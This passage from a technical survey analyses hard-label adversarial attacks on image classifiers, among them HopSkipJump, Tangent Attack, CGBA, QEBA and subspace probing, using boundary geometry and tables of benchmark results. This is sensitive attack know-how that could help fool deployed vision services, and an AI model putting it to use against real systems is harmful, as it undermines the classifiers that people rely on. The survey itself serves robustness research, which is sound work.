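The first row shows that the triangle alone isn't enough. If a direction has only three components, it changes just three pixel values when the components are pixels, but the whole image when they are wave patterns.

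The difference between the second row and the last two is harder to interpret. A DCT with the usual scaling preserves lengths and angles, so a triangle built in frequency space is the same triangle in pixel space, apart from the limits on pixel values. Working in frequency space therefore can't by itself improve the geometry. The versions must also differ in something else, such as the frequencies they draw from, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

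The rule for adjusting α had a smaller effect. A change of 0.01 radians after a success worked better than 0.005 or 0.05, and the best ratio of the decrease to the increase was 0.05. Wider limits on α reduced the success rate, mainly with larger budgets.

### Where random directions run out

Triangle Attack succeeds quickly under loose perturbation limits but stalls under strict ones. At the 0.01 limit on ResNet-18, it reached success rates of up to 50% with fewer queries than its competitors, but never exceeded 60% within 10,000 queries. Wang and colleagues accept this as a limitation of relying on geometry alone.

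The fixed smallest angle offers a more specific explanation. Starting from a point on a flat boundary, a triangle with β of at least 11.25° can shrink the distance only if ψ is at least about 5.6°, whatever α is. In the running example, which searches all 150,528 dimensions, the typical ψ falls below this angle at a distance of about 6. Searching low-frequency directions should move this limit closer to the image but not remove it. SurFree has no such limit because it keeps reducing its test angles, but its gains still become tiny, and QEBA overtook it on ImageNet at around 3,750 queries.

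Wang and colleagues remedy the stall by estimating the normal again. Their hybrid runs Triangle Attack for the first 2,000 queries and then adds QEBA's gradient estimation. At the 0.01 limit, it reached a 95% success rate with 7,000 queries, while the best competing attack reached 92% with 9,000. This fits the calculation for a flat boundary, in which random directions make progress with few queries far from the boundary's nearest point but make little progress close to it.

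Attacks that avoid estimating the normal can still have plateaus. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) criticises normal estimation for the number of queries it needs, and contrasts it with Opt and Sign-OPT, which instead optimise the direction from the original image. But Sign-OPT combines the signs of changes along many random directions, typically 200, before it updates that direction, so the attacker still has to wait for a batch of answers to improve the perturbation.

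Recent papers classify random-direction attacks such as SurFree and Triangle Attack differently. *GuidedRay* (2026) lists these two with CGBA, as attacks that use the geometry of the boundary. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, group them with Boundary Attack, which searches at random. Their own attack estimates the normal, with probes placed in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images from a much shorter code. It follows CGBA's semicircle in that representation because they expect straight-line approximations to fail where the boundary bends sharply.

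## What changes when the boundary is curved?

qFool, GeoDA and SurFree treat the boundary as a hyperplane, and HopSkipJump's long steps are safe only if it nearly is one. To measure how far a boundary departs from flatness, take the largest ball that touches it at one point without crossing it. The radius R of this ball is the radius of curvature, and 1/R is the curvature. A flat boundary has an infinitely large ball. Every boundary point has one such ball on each side, and the attacker's prospects depend on which side has the small one.

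If the small ball is on the original image's side, the boundary curves around the image, which helps the attacker. In the running example, the boundary is 0.16 from the image. A line from the image perpendicular to the normal never meets a flat boundary, but if the image's region is a ball of radius 100, the line leaves it after √(2 × 100 × 0.16), or about 5.7.

Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius R at distance r from the image. A straight line from the image reaches it only if the cosine between the line and the boundary normal is at least √(2Rr + r²)/(R + r). For R = 100 and r = 0.16, that minimum is 0.057. An estimate from 100 probes has a cosine of 0.021, so GeoDA's search along it would never find an adversarial image. Reaching 0.057 would take about 760 probes.

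### How curved are real boundaries?

*Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 paper by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard as experimental evidence that deep networks have smooth decision boundaries with low curvature. According to *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, the 2016 paper mainly proved how a limit on curvature affects robustness to different kinds of noise, and did not study how large the curvature is.

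*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* estimates curvature from labels alone, in the plane that contains the original image, the current boundary point and the estimated normal. The attack first finds a second boundary point in this plane. Many circles pass through both boundary points, and each has one point closest to the original image. These closest points form a curve. A binary search along the curve finds where it meets the real boundary, which identifies the matching circle and its radius.

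The next table gives the typical radius for standard classifiers as a multiple of the current distance from the original. The paper reports average logarithms of the curvature. These must be natural logarithms, because the paper discards curvatures above 1,000 but reports averages above 3, which is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000.

| L2 distance from the original | Radius, targeted attack | Radius, untargeted attack |
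|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0 to 10 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 to 20 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, 20 to 30 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, 30 to 40 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0 to 1 | 5.3 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 to 3 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 to 4 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Targeted attacks face much more sharply curved boundaries than untargeted attacks do, especially on ImageNet. Even the untargeted boundaries curve substantially over distances comparable to the size of the perturbation.

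These radii are smaller than the radius of the touching ball because they belong to circles in one slice of the image space. A plane that cuts a ball of radius R at a slant leaves a disc whose radius is R times the cosine of the angle between the plane and the normal. In high dimensions that cosine is small, because neither the perturbation nor the estimated normal is close to the true normal. At a cosine of 0.05, a measured radius of 0.11 times the distance corresponds to a ball of radius 2.2 times the distance. This explanation is consistent with the paper's own test on CIFAR-10, where the typical measured curvature fell from 6.0 to 4.4 when the first batch was raised from 10 to 40 probes. The method also searches only among circles that bulge towards the original image, so it measures a boundary that wraps around the image as flat.

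The paper also compared a standard ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained ones, which had been trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. At distances of 30 to 40, the typical radius for targeted attacks was 4% of the distance for the standard network and 45% to 84% for the others. The slant of the slice may account for part of this gap. An adversarially trained network's boundary is further from the image, so a perturbation of a given length is better aligned with the normal, and the slice cuts the boundary less obliquely. More robust networks also didn't always have flatter boundaries. The adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on 29% of test images had a more curved boundary at these distances than the one that withstood them on 26%.

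Attack results have led to opposite guesses about the boundaries of adversarially trained networks. Reza and colleagues suggest that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which would explain why their attack does well against these networks. Ma and colleagues suspect that the boundaries of adversarially trained ImageNet networks are extremely curved for untargeted attacks, because HopSkipJump beat their own method in that setting. The measurements support Reza and colleagues for targeted attacks but leave the untargeted case open, because they cover untargeted boundaries only for standard networks.

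### Why targeted attacks suffer most

Reza and colleagues traced the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. They estimated the normal with 400 queries, then turned the search direction step by step from the first boundary point towards the estimate, recording where each direction met the boundary. The boundaries curved gently in the untargeted attacks but sharply around a narrow adversarial region in the targeted ones.

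A targeted attacker has to stay inside the region of one class, and *GuidedRay* gives a sense of how narrow that region is. It moved 5,000 ImageNet images in directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and tried 200 distances along each. When the signs of the changes came from a randomly chosen image of another class, 0.5% of the directions reached the target class, compared with 10.1% when they came from an image of the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the shares were 21% and 39%.

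Curvature is a bigger problem far from the original image, because its effect on the search depends on the radius of curvature relative to that distance. Targeted attacks start far away, at a distance of around 85 in Reza and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. A bend that is negligible at a distance of 1 can make the search miss the adversarial region completely at 85.

However, a single rounded target region can't explain HopSkipJump's slow targeted progress. If the region were a ball whose nearest point was at the Carlini–Wagner distance of 0.96, its radius would have to be at least 3,800 for the first boundary point to be 85 away. A ball that large would be almost flat on the scale of the attack, which again suggests that the region has several bulges.

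### Tangent Attack: a better place to jump to

Tangent Attack, by Ma and colleagues, keeps HopSkipJump's estimate of the normal and its straight return towards the original x, but jumps from the boundary point z to a different point.

An attacker who jumps a distance ρ from z into the adversarial side can land anywhere on a hemisphere of radius ρ around z. Ma and colleagues prove that the best choice is a point where a line from x is tangent to the hemisphere. There are infinitely many such points, and the best is the one furthest from the boundary. It lies in the plane that contains x, z and the normal, so the problem is two-dimensional regardless of image size.

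Let D be the distance from x to z, α the angle between the boundary and the line from z to x, n the estimated normal, and t the unit vector from z along the boundary towards the point beneath x. The tangent point is

k = z + ρ cos γ · t + ρ sin γ · n

where γ = β − α and cos β = ρ/D.

The proof assumes that the boundary is flat, that n is exact, and that the jump is short enough for a tangent point to exist on the adversarial side. In round t, the attack starts with ρ = D/√t and halves ρ until k is adversarial.

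A tangent line meets the radius at a right angle, so the triangle formed by x, k and z has a right angle at k. This places k on the circle with diameter xz, the same circle that SurFree searches. Every other point on this circle is closer to x than z is, so moving from z to k shortens the perturbation if k is adversarial, whereas a HopSkipJump step doesn't guarantee a shorter perturbation even when it lands on an adversarial point.

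On a flat boundary, Tangent Attack gains little over HopSkipJump after the first few rounds. When the estimated normal is perpendicular to the perturbation, HopSkipJump's step turns the perturbation by an angle whose tangent is ρ/D, and Tangent Attack's by an angle whose sine is ρ/D. In round 16, where ρ = D/4, these angles are 14.0° and 14.5°.

For curved boundaries, Ma and colleagues stretch the hemisphere into half an ellipsoid, with radius L along the normal and a smaller radius S = L/1.1 (ImageNet) or L/1.5 (CIFAR-10) along the boundary. The jump then goes less far sideways for the same height, so it is more likely to stay inside a region that narrows. If x has coordinates (x₀, z₀) along t and n, measured from z, the new tangent point (x_k, z_k) satisfies

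x_k x₀/S² + z_k z₀/L² = 1

and also lies on the ellipse. This version applies only if the boundary bends towards the adversarial side. If it bends the other way, the ordinary tangent point is still better than HopSkipJump's.

The comparison with HopSkipJump isolates the effect of the jump because Ma and colleagues gave both attacks the same batch sizes and binary-search thresholds. The table gives mean L2 distances on ImageNet.

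| Network and goal | Queries | HopSkipJump | Hemisphere | Half ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, targeted | 1,000 | 95.3 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Inception-v3, targeted | 5,000 | 52.5 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-101, targeted | 5,000 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 5,000 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| ResNet-101, untargeted | 5,000 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

Across the four ImageNet networks, the hemisphere shortened targeted perturbations by 11% to 20% after 5,000 queries and changed untargeted ones by at most 3%. On CIFAR-10 the differences were mostly within 3%. The ellipsoid made little difference, and the attack wasn't sensitive to how much Ma and colleagues stretched it. The new jump didn't generally help L-infinity attacks, since the theorem concerns L2 distance. On ResNet-101 it did worse than HopSkipJump, with an untargeted L-infinity distance of 0.064 after 5,000 queries,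 compared with 0.049.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the advantage in targeted attacks arises because a narrow, scattered target region makes the boundary locally smoother. Although the gain is real, the traced boundaries and the curvature estimates both contradict this explanation, so the cause is unclear.

### CGBA: searching along the semicircle

Tangent Attack's theorem gives the best point for a given jump length, but the halving rule sets that length. As the length grows, the tangent point moves along the circle from z towards x. CGBA searches along this arc instead of picking one point on it.

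CGBA estimates the normal with 30√t probes in round t. It then tests points on the side of the circle that the estimate points to, at angles of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on from the current perturbation, measured at x, until it finds one that is not adversarial. Finally, it runs a binary search along the arc between that point and z.

One end of the arc, z, is adversarial and the other, x, is not, so the arc must cross the boundary somewhere. Reza and colleagues prove this only for a parabolic boundary, but the argument holds for any shape. A straight line from x might not cross the boundary, because only the label at x is known.

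The guarantee doesn't ensure progress, because if the arc leaves the adversarial side immediately, the crossing is z itself and the perturbation gets no smaller. The arc starts at right angles to the perturbation, towards the estimated normal, so it begins inside the adversarial side if the part of the estimate perpendicular to the perturbation points to the correct side of the boundary. This is almost always true early on, when even 100 probes give an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is eight times that of a typical random direction. It becomes less certain as the perturbation lines up with the normal, because the normal then has only a small component perpendicular to the perturbation.

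Reza and colleagues work through a parabola whose tip is at distance h from x. They take z to be the point where a line from x just grazes the curve. If this line makes an angle of more than 45° with the tangent at the tip, a search from x along the exact normal misses the adversarial region. At 45° it hits the boundary at 2.83h, exactly as far away as z, so the attack would repeat itself forever. The semicircle finds a point at 1.12h, which is 60% closer. (Their printed equation for this case has a plus sign where it needs a minus and has no real solution as it stands, but the result is correct.)

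As for experiments, the comparison with GeoDA's straight search, which used the same estimates for both, isolates the semicircle. Another comparison isolates the normal, because SurFree searches the same circle in a random plane. Reza and colleagues ran both attacks on 100 ImageNet images in subspaces of the same size:

| Image side reduced by | Queries | SurFree | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 1,000 | 8.93 | 10.49 |
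| 4/3 | 5,000 | 2.57 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 9.88 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 3.02 | 1.49 |

In the small subspace, choosing the plane with an estimated normal nearly halved the distance. In the large one, where the estimate is less accurate, random planes gave a smaller distance after 1,000 queries. Both the arc and the estimate therefore contribute, but how much the estimate helps depends on the number of dimensions searched.

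### CGBA-H: returning in a straight line

The semicircle works poorly when the adversarial region is narrow. It exits the region close to z, but the part of the region closest to x may lie in a direction nearer to the current perturbation. At the end of each round, CGBA-H instead tests points on the same semicircle at half the angle between the perturbation and the estimated normal, then a quarter, an eighth and so on, until one is adversarial. It then runs an ordinary binary search from that point straight towards x.

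A calculation in two dimensions shows the effect of curvature. The current distance is 1, and the boundary is either a straight line or a circle of radius 0.1 enclosing the adversarial region. That radius is close to the one measured for targeted attacks on ImageNet. The estimated normal is perpendicular to the perturbation, while the boundary's true normal within the plane is 60° from the perturbation. HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack use their first-round step lengths.

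| Search | Distance after one round, straight boundary | Distance after one round, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | 0.58 | no crossing found |
| HopSkipJump | 0.52 | 0.963 |
| Tangent Attack | 0.58 | 0.963 |
| CGBA | 0.50 | 0.988 |
| CGBA-H | 0.52 | 0.955 |
| Closest point in the plane | 0.50 | 0.954 |

Curvature reduces the attacks' progress by far more than a better search method can recover. Every method cuts the distance by at least 42% on the straight boundary, but on the curved one the best possible cut is 4.6%, and CGBA achieves only a quarter of that.

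CGBA and CGBA-H use the same kind of estimate and the same batch sizes, so comparing them isolates the effect of the return to the boundary. On ResNet-50, the median targeted distance after 5,000 queries was 41.7 for CGBA and 21.8 for CGBA-H. After 20,000 queries it was 5.4 and 4.0. In untargeted attacks, CGBA-H was slightly ahead at 1,000 queries (5.78 against 6.03) and slightly behind from 2,500 onwards. On CIFAR-10, CGBA also overtook CGBA-H in targeted attacks at large query budgets. This matches the curvature table, in which the targeted boundary becomes flatter relative to the distance as the attack gets closer, particularly on CIFAR-10.

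Reza and colleagues made the same comparison on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* measured only convolutional networks. On the transformer, the targeted distances after 5,000 queries were 24.5 for CGBA and 16.2 for CGBA-H, a smaller ratio than on ResNet-50. This is weak evidence that the transformer's target regions are less sharply curved.

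CGBA-H is also closer to Tangent Attack than their descriptions suggest. Both test points on the same circle, in the same plane, then return in a straight line. They differ in which points they test and in the size of the probe batches. On ImageNet, CGBA-H reached a targeted distance of 21.8 after 5,000 queries, compared with 31.9 for Tangent Attack, but CGBA-H searched a low-frequency subspace and Tangent Attack searched the full space. On CIFAR-10, both attacked an 18-layer network and searched the full space. The distances there were 1.26 for CGBA-H and 1.66 for Tangent Attack after 1,000 queries, 0.385 and 0.408 after 5,000, and 0.251 and 0.256 after 20,000. Most of CGBA-H's advantage on ImageNet thus seems to come from the subspace.

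Measuring the curvature during the attack and using it to choose the next point adds little more. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* does this by following its curve of closest points. In 100 targeted attacks on ResNet-50, its better version had a mean distance of 62.8 after 1,000 queries, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H and 89.1 for CGBA. The version that followed the curve exactly did worse than CGBA-H, at 64.2, because it sometimes got stuck in a local minimum.

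### TtBA: two thirds of the way to the bridge

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) mixes the direction of the current perturbation with the estimated normal, which has weight k. As k grows from 0, the direction turns from the current one towards the normal, and the distance to the boundary falls and then rises, returning to its current value at k_bridge. The attack finds k_bridge by binary search, with one query per value, because an image in the new direction at the current distance is adversarial if the boundary there is closer.

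Wang, Zuo and colleagues observed that setting the weight k to ⅔ k_bridge gives a nearly optimal direction. The weight changes every round because k_bridge does.

Simple geometry explains why a fixed ratio can work, though it doesn't give two thirds as the best one. If the boundary in the plane is a straight line or a circle, the distance changes symmetrically on either side of the closest direction, so the best angle is half the angle of the bridge. For small angles, the distance saved is a parabola with its peak at one half, so an error in the ratio loses little of the possible saving. Going two thirds of the way still saves 1 − (1/3)², or 89%, of the possible amount. Real boundaries may well bend in a way that moves the best ratio closer to two thirds.

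The rule also adapts to sharp curvature without measuring it, because the bridge is close to the current direction when the region is narrow. In the curved example above, the bridge is 9.4° away, and two thirds of k_bridge gives a cut of about 4.3%, compared with 4.5% for CGBA-H. With the example's straight boundary, the bridge would lie beyond the estimated normal, where no positive weight can reach it, so the attack needs an upper limit on k.

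Once the perturbation reaches a local optimum, where every small change of direction makes it longer, no choice of direction within a plane helps. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also address such points, and report better results than earlier attacks on most of the networks they tested, across five data sets from MNIST to ImageNet. They compared complete attacks, so their results don't separate the contribution of the two-thirds rule from that of the normal estimate.

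## Why do low-frequency subspaces help, and when do they hurt?

With 1,000 probes on a 224 × 224 colour image, the estimated normal has a cosine of only 0.065 with the true one. For a flat boundary, this cosine is 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)), which depends only on the number of probes B and the dimension d. An attacker who can't use more probes can try to reduce d by drawing them from an m-dimensional subspace of the image space. qFool, GeoDA, SurFree and CGBA all have versions that do this, usually with smooth wave patterns.

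### Probes made of wave patterns

The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which SurFree also uses. In one colour channel of N × N pixels, the pattern with indices j and k has a value at pixel (a, b) proportional to

cos(π(a + ½)j/N) × cos(π(b + ½)k/N)

The index j counts half-waves from top to bottom, and k counts them from left to right. The pattern (0, 0) is uniform, and patterns get finer as the indices grow. Each channel has N² patterns, all perpendicular to one another. Scaled to unit length, the patterns form another set of d axes for the same image space.

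A low-frequency subspace keeps only the patterns whose indices are below a cutoff. For qFool, Liu and colleagues keep the lowest 75 × 75. This appears to be the number per colour channel, since they give the full dimension as 224 × 224. Three channels would then give m = 16,875, or 11% of d. The finest of these patterns has half-waves about three pixels wide, so the subspace still contains a good deal of detail.

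To make a probe, the attacker draws m Gaussian weights and adds the weighted sum of the patterns to the boundary point. The rest of the attack stays the same. Rahmati and colleagues get the same probes for GeoDA by setting its covariance matrix to the average of sᵢsᵢᵀ over the selected patterns sᵢ. The signed average of the probes then points along the part of the normal that lies in the subspace, and the attacker learns nothing about the rest of the normal.

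### The break-even condition

Let ρ be the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace, so that ρ = 1 if the normal lies entirely inside it. We can write the normal as n = ρp + √(1 − ρ²)q, where p is a unit vector in the subspace and q is perpendicular to the subspace. A probe from the subspace has no component along q. On a flat boundary its label therefore depends only on p, and the attacker is estimating p in m dimensions instead of n in d dimensions. The estimate has a cosine of 1/√(1 + πm/(2B)) with p, and so with the true normal it has a cosine of

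ρ/√(1 + πm/(2B))

This is better than the full-space estimate if

ρ > √((1 + πm/(2B)) / (1 + πd/(2B)))

For qFool's subspace and 1,000 queries, the threshold is √(27.5/237.4) = 0.34. A random subspace of the same size would contain √(m/d) = 0.335 of the normal, just below the threshold. Reducing the dimension therefore gains nothing by itself, because a random subspace removes as much of the signal as of the noise.

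The gain has to come from the boundary normal being concentrated in the low-frequency subspace. Liu and colleagues instead attribute it to a fixed number of probes covering a small space more densely, so that the components perpendicular to the normal cancel better. This effect is real, but a random subspace of the same size would produce it too.

The next table gives the smallest useful ρ for three sizes of subspace, when the attacker makes one estimate from B probes.

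| Patterns per channel | m | ρ of a random subspace | Threshold, 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 75 × 75 | 16,875 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

As long as B is much smaller than m, the subspace multiplies the cosine by about ρ√(d/m). Li and colleagues found ρ = 0.5 for a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions. This doubles the cosine, which would take four times as many queries in the full space.

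Their theorem for perpendicular probes gives the same factor. The expected cosine is at most cρ√(B/m), where c is close to 0.80. For 100 queries this bound is 0.041, twice the full-space value. The paper gives the improved cosine as "around 0.06", which can't be right, because ρ√(B/m) is only 0.052 and c is less than 1.

Subspace probes can also help by moving farther along the normal. A probe of length δ typically moves ρδ/√m in that direction, compared with δ/√d for a full-space probe. In Li and colleagues' example, the subspace probe moves twice as far, so more probes cross the boundary when the binary search has stopped slightly inside the adversarial side.

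### Is the normal concentrated in low frequencies?

Li and colleagues' measurement is the most direct evidence, since a random subspace of that size would have ρ = 0.25. The other evidence is that some attacks reached smaller distances in a subspace than in the full space.

Liu and colleagues ran qFool with a range of subspace sizes on 250 ImageNet training images and three networks. The distance was smallest for subspaces of 70 × 70 to 90 × 90 patterns. They then compared the 75 × 75 subspace with the full space on 50 images, using up to 10,000 queries. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of ρ, calculated from the reduction in distance as if the attack had used all 10,000 queries in one batch on a flat boundary.

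| Network | Mean squared error, full space | Mean squared error, subspace | Reduction in L2 distance | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 37% | 0.61 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% | 0.34 |

Inception-v3 takes larger images (299 × 299), for which a random subspace would have ρ = 0.25. The implied shares for the other two networks are close to Li and colleagues' 0.5.

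Rahmati and colleagues say that the DCT subspace reduced GeoDA's L2 distance by about 27%. Their median distances on ResNet-50 show that the gain depends on the budget:

| Queries | L2, full space | L2, subspace | L-infinity, full space | L-infinity, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

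The reduction in L2 distance falls from 31% to 25% and then to 5%. The flat-boundary formula predicts a much slower decline. With ρ = 0.49, which matches the result at 1,000 queries, it predicts a reduction of about a quarter at 20,000. The gain may shrink faster than predicted because the boundary normal has less low-frequency content close to the original image than far from it.

The L-infinity distance, in contrast, falls by 58% at 1,000 queries and by 67% at 20,000. The formula doesn't explain this result. It predicts about the same gain for both distances, because taking the signs of the estimate lowers both cosines by the same factor.

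QEBA follows the same loop as HopSkipJump but draws its probes from a subspace. Maho and colleagues ran both on 350 ImageNet images and ResNet-18, with QEBA restricted to the lowest 25% of frequencies. Within 2,000 queries, QEBA got below an L2 distance of 5 on 47% of the images, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump.

Low-frequency directions also help attacks that don't estimate the normal, such as Triangle Attack, but the evidence from SurFree is puzzling. Maho and colleagues also drew SurFree's random directions from a DCT of the whole image instead of its usual 8 × 8 pixel blocks. The table compares the mean distances on ResNet-18, without shaping:

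| Source of directions | Share of frequencies kept | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 100% | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| DCT of the whole image | 50% | 26.5 | 15.4 |
| DCT of the whole image | 25% | 32.1 | 21.2 |
| DCT of 8 × 8 blocks | 50% | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| DCT of 8 × 8 blocks | 25% | 18.3 | 9.9 |

On a flat boundary, a random direction from a subspace is ρ²d/m times as useful as a random direction in pixel space. Keeping 25% of the frequencies should therefore help if ρ is above 0.5. Li and colleagues found a ρ of 0.5 in a subspace a quarter of this size, also for ResNet-18, but the whole-image DCT still did worse than pixel values.

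Maho and colleagues prefer blocks because they balance precision in space against precision in frequency. But the two 25% subspaces have the same number of dimensions and nearly the same cutoff, since both keep patterns with half-waves as short as two or three pixels. They should contain similar shares of the normal, so the low-frequency share alone can't explain a distance twice as large. The effect of SurFree's long jumps may depend on a pattern's shape in ways that the flat-boundary calculation leaves out, or the two versions may have differed in some other way.

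### How large should the subspace be?

A larger subspace contains more of the normal but also adds noise. The formula gives a rule for when an extra pattern is worth including. If the pattern contains a share ε of the normal's squared length, it improves the estimate when

ε > ρ²/(m + 2B/π)

The patterns already in the subspace contain an average of ρ²/m each. With qFool's 16,875 patterns and 1,000 queries, a new pattern must contain at least 96% of that average to be worth adding. The threshold falls to 73% with 10,000 queries and 21% with 100,000. The best subspace size therefore grows with the number of queries, and a subspace tuned for one number of queries will be too small for a much larger number.

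*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that an optimal scale exists for this kind of estimate. The analysis covers nonlinear ways of producing probes as well as linear subspaces. It bounds the expected cosine and gives concentration bounds, which limit how far a single estimate is likely to fall from the expected value. The concentration bounds matter because an attacker makes each estimate only once.

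Their attack, PSBA, generates its probes with a progressively grown generative network, which learns to produce small images first and larger ones later. Each stage of training gives the attacker probes at a different scale. According to the benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023), PSBA adaptively searches for the best scale among image resolutions, frequency bands or principal components. It otherwise follows HopSkipJump's loop, as QEBA does. Zhang and colleagues report that using the optimal scale makes the attack significantly more efficient.

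The best scale depends on the model as well as the query budget. Liu and colleagues chose theirs using 250 extra images and networks they could query freely. An attacker targeting a commercial service would have to tune the scale on a local model and hope the result carries over, or use part of the query budget to compare scales.

### Subspaces learned from other models

Li and colleagues built three versions of QEBA, each with a different subspace.

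QEBA-S draws a small random image, with sides shorter by a factor r, and enlarges it to full size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel from its neighbours. The rationale is that the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, so an enlarged image can approximate it. Each pixel of the small image becomes a blurred spot that overlaps the spots next to it, so the directions these spots define aren't perpendicular. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes perpendicular directions, so it covers QEBA-S only approximately.

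QEBA-F uses the lowest DCT frequencies. It is nearly the same as the subspace version of qFool, except for the cutoff and the steps between estimates.

QEBA-I learns its subspace from other models. The attacker computes the gradients of one or more reference models for many images, then uses principal component analysis to find the m directions that together contain the largest share of the gradients' squared length. This subspace has the highest average ρ² on the reference gradients of any m-dimensional linear subspace. How well it works on the target depends on how similar the target's gradients are to those of the reference models. Li and colleagues say that the reference models don't need the same training data as the target.

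QEBA-I also takes a lot of memory and computation to prepare. A basis of 9,408 vectors, each with 150,528 entries, takes up 5.7 GB in single precision, and finding that many components requires at least as many gradients. Li and colleagues make this feasible by using a randomized algorithm and storing the gradients row by row.

They tested the three versions on ResNet-18, with 50 pairs of images from ImageNet and 50 from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. All three reached smaller distances than HopSkipJump. They suggest that the ranking of the subspaces depends on the data, the smoothness of the model and the attack's goal. They also report a 100% success rate, but this kind of targeted attack starts from an image that already has the target label, so every run succeeds in that sense and only the distance is informative.

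NonLinear-BA replaces the linear subspace with a neural network. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyses a general function that turns a short random vector into a full-sized probe. *BlackboxBench* describes this function as the decoder of an autoencoder or variational autoencoder, or the generator of a generative adversarial network, all of which learn to produce realistic outputs from short vectors. Because the function is nonlinear, its outputs can cover a set of directions that no single linear subspace of the same dimension contains.

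The paper gives lower and upper bounds on the cosine for linear and nonlinear projections, and conditions that show which is better. Its abstract says that each has the advantage under different conditions. In their survey, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues summarize the result as a higher lower bound on the cosine for the nonlinear version. That doesn't guarantee a higher cosine, so the abstract's wording is safer.

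QEBA-I and NonLinear-BA need only labels from the target model, but they relax the hard-label setting by assuming the attacker has other models with accessible gradients.

### Borrowing a direction for one image

An attacker with a substitute model can learn a general subspace from it, and can also use its boundary normal g for the particular image under attack. This normal spans a one-dimensional subspace whose ρ is the cosine between g and the true normal. By the break-even condition, g alone is better than a full-space estimate from 1,000 queries if that cosine is above 0.065.

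GeoDA biases its probes towards g. Rahmati and colleagues took g from DeepFool, a white-box attack, on ResNet-34 and used it to attack ResNet-50. They report that this significantly improved the estimate, but show the result only as a curve.

On a flat boundary, tilting the probes is a poor way to combine the two sources. Suppose that g has a cosine of 0.1 with the normal and that the attacker submits 1,000 probes. Without g, the estimate has a cosine of 0.065. Tilting improves on this only if β, the weight of the untilted part in GeoDA's covariance formula, is very small. The cosine is 0.083 with β = 0.01 and 0.098 with β = 0.001, both lower than the 0.1 from using g with no probes. Keeping the probes untilted and taking the best weighted average of their estimate and g gives a cosine of 0.12.

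CGBA's semicircular search, in the plane of the two directions, would find a good mix with about ten queries.

### Latent Geometric Chords

*Latent Geometric Chords*, by Khine and colleagues, also uses a decoder, but the whole search takes place among the decoder's codes. Earlier attacks of this type submit the decoded image itself. That image differs from the original before the attack has changed anything, because an autoencoder loses fine detail. Khine and colleagues avoid the problem by submitting

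x + G(z) − G(z₀)

where G is the decoder, z₀ is the code of the original image x, and z is the code under test. The reconstruction error is the same in both decoded images, so it cancels, and z = z₀ gives exactly the original. Each query changes x only by the difference between the two decodings.

The attack then runs CGBA on the codes and decodes each one only to query the classifier. Khine and colleagues use a single autoencoder trained on ImageNet in their main experiments, even for photographs of places and faces.

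They argue that adding a difference expands the search space to up to 2k dimensions, where k is the length of the code. Their theorem is correct, but it bounds the dimension of the set of differences between any two decoded images, so it doesn't apply to an attack on one image. In that case G(z₀) is fixed, and the possible changes are the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant. A shift doesn't add dimensions, so the limit is still k.

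The semicircle's guarantee also weakens. Every point on the arc has a code closer to z₀ than the current code, but because the decoder is nonlinear, the decoded image may be further from x than the current image.

Targeted attacks need a starting code that decodes to the target class. If encoding a target image doesn't give one, Khine and colleagues adjust the code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on the classification loss. They don't specify which model supplies the gradient. A hard-label attacker can't get it from the model under attack, so would need a substitute model for this step.

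In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, CGBA started well but fell behind HopSkipJump. CGBA searched a low-frequency DCT subspace, with the image sides reduced by a factor of 4, and HopSkipJump searched the full space. The table gives mean L2 distances over 200 ImageNet images.

| Queries | Latent Geometric Chords | CGBA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
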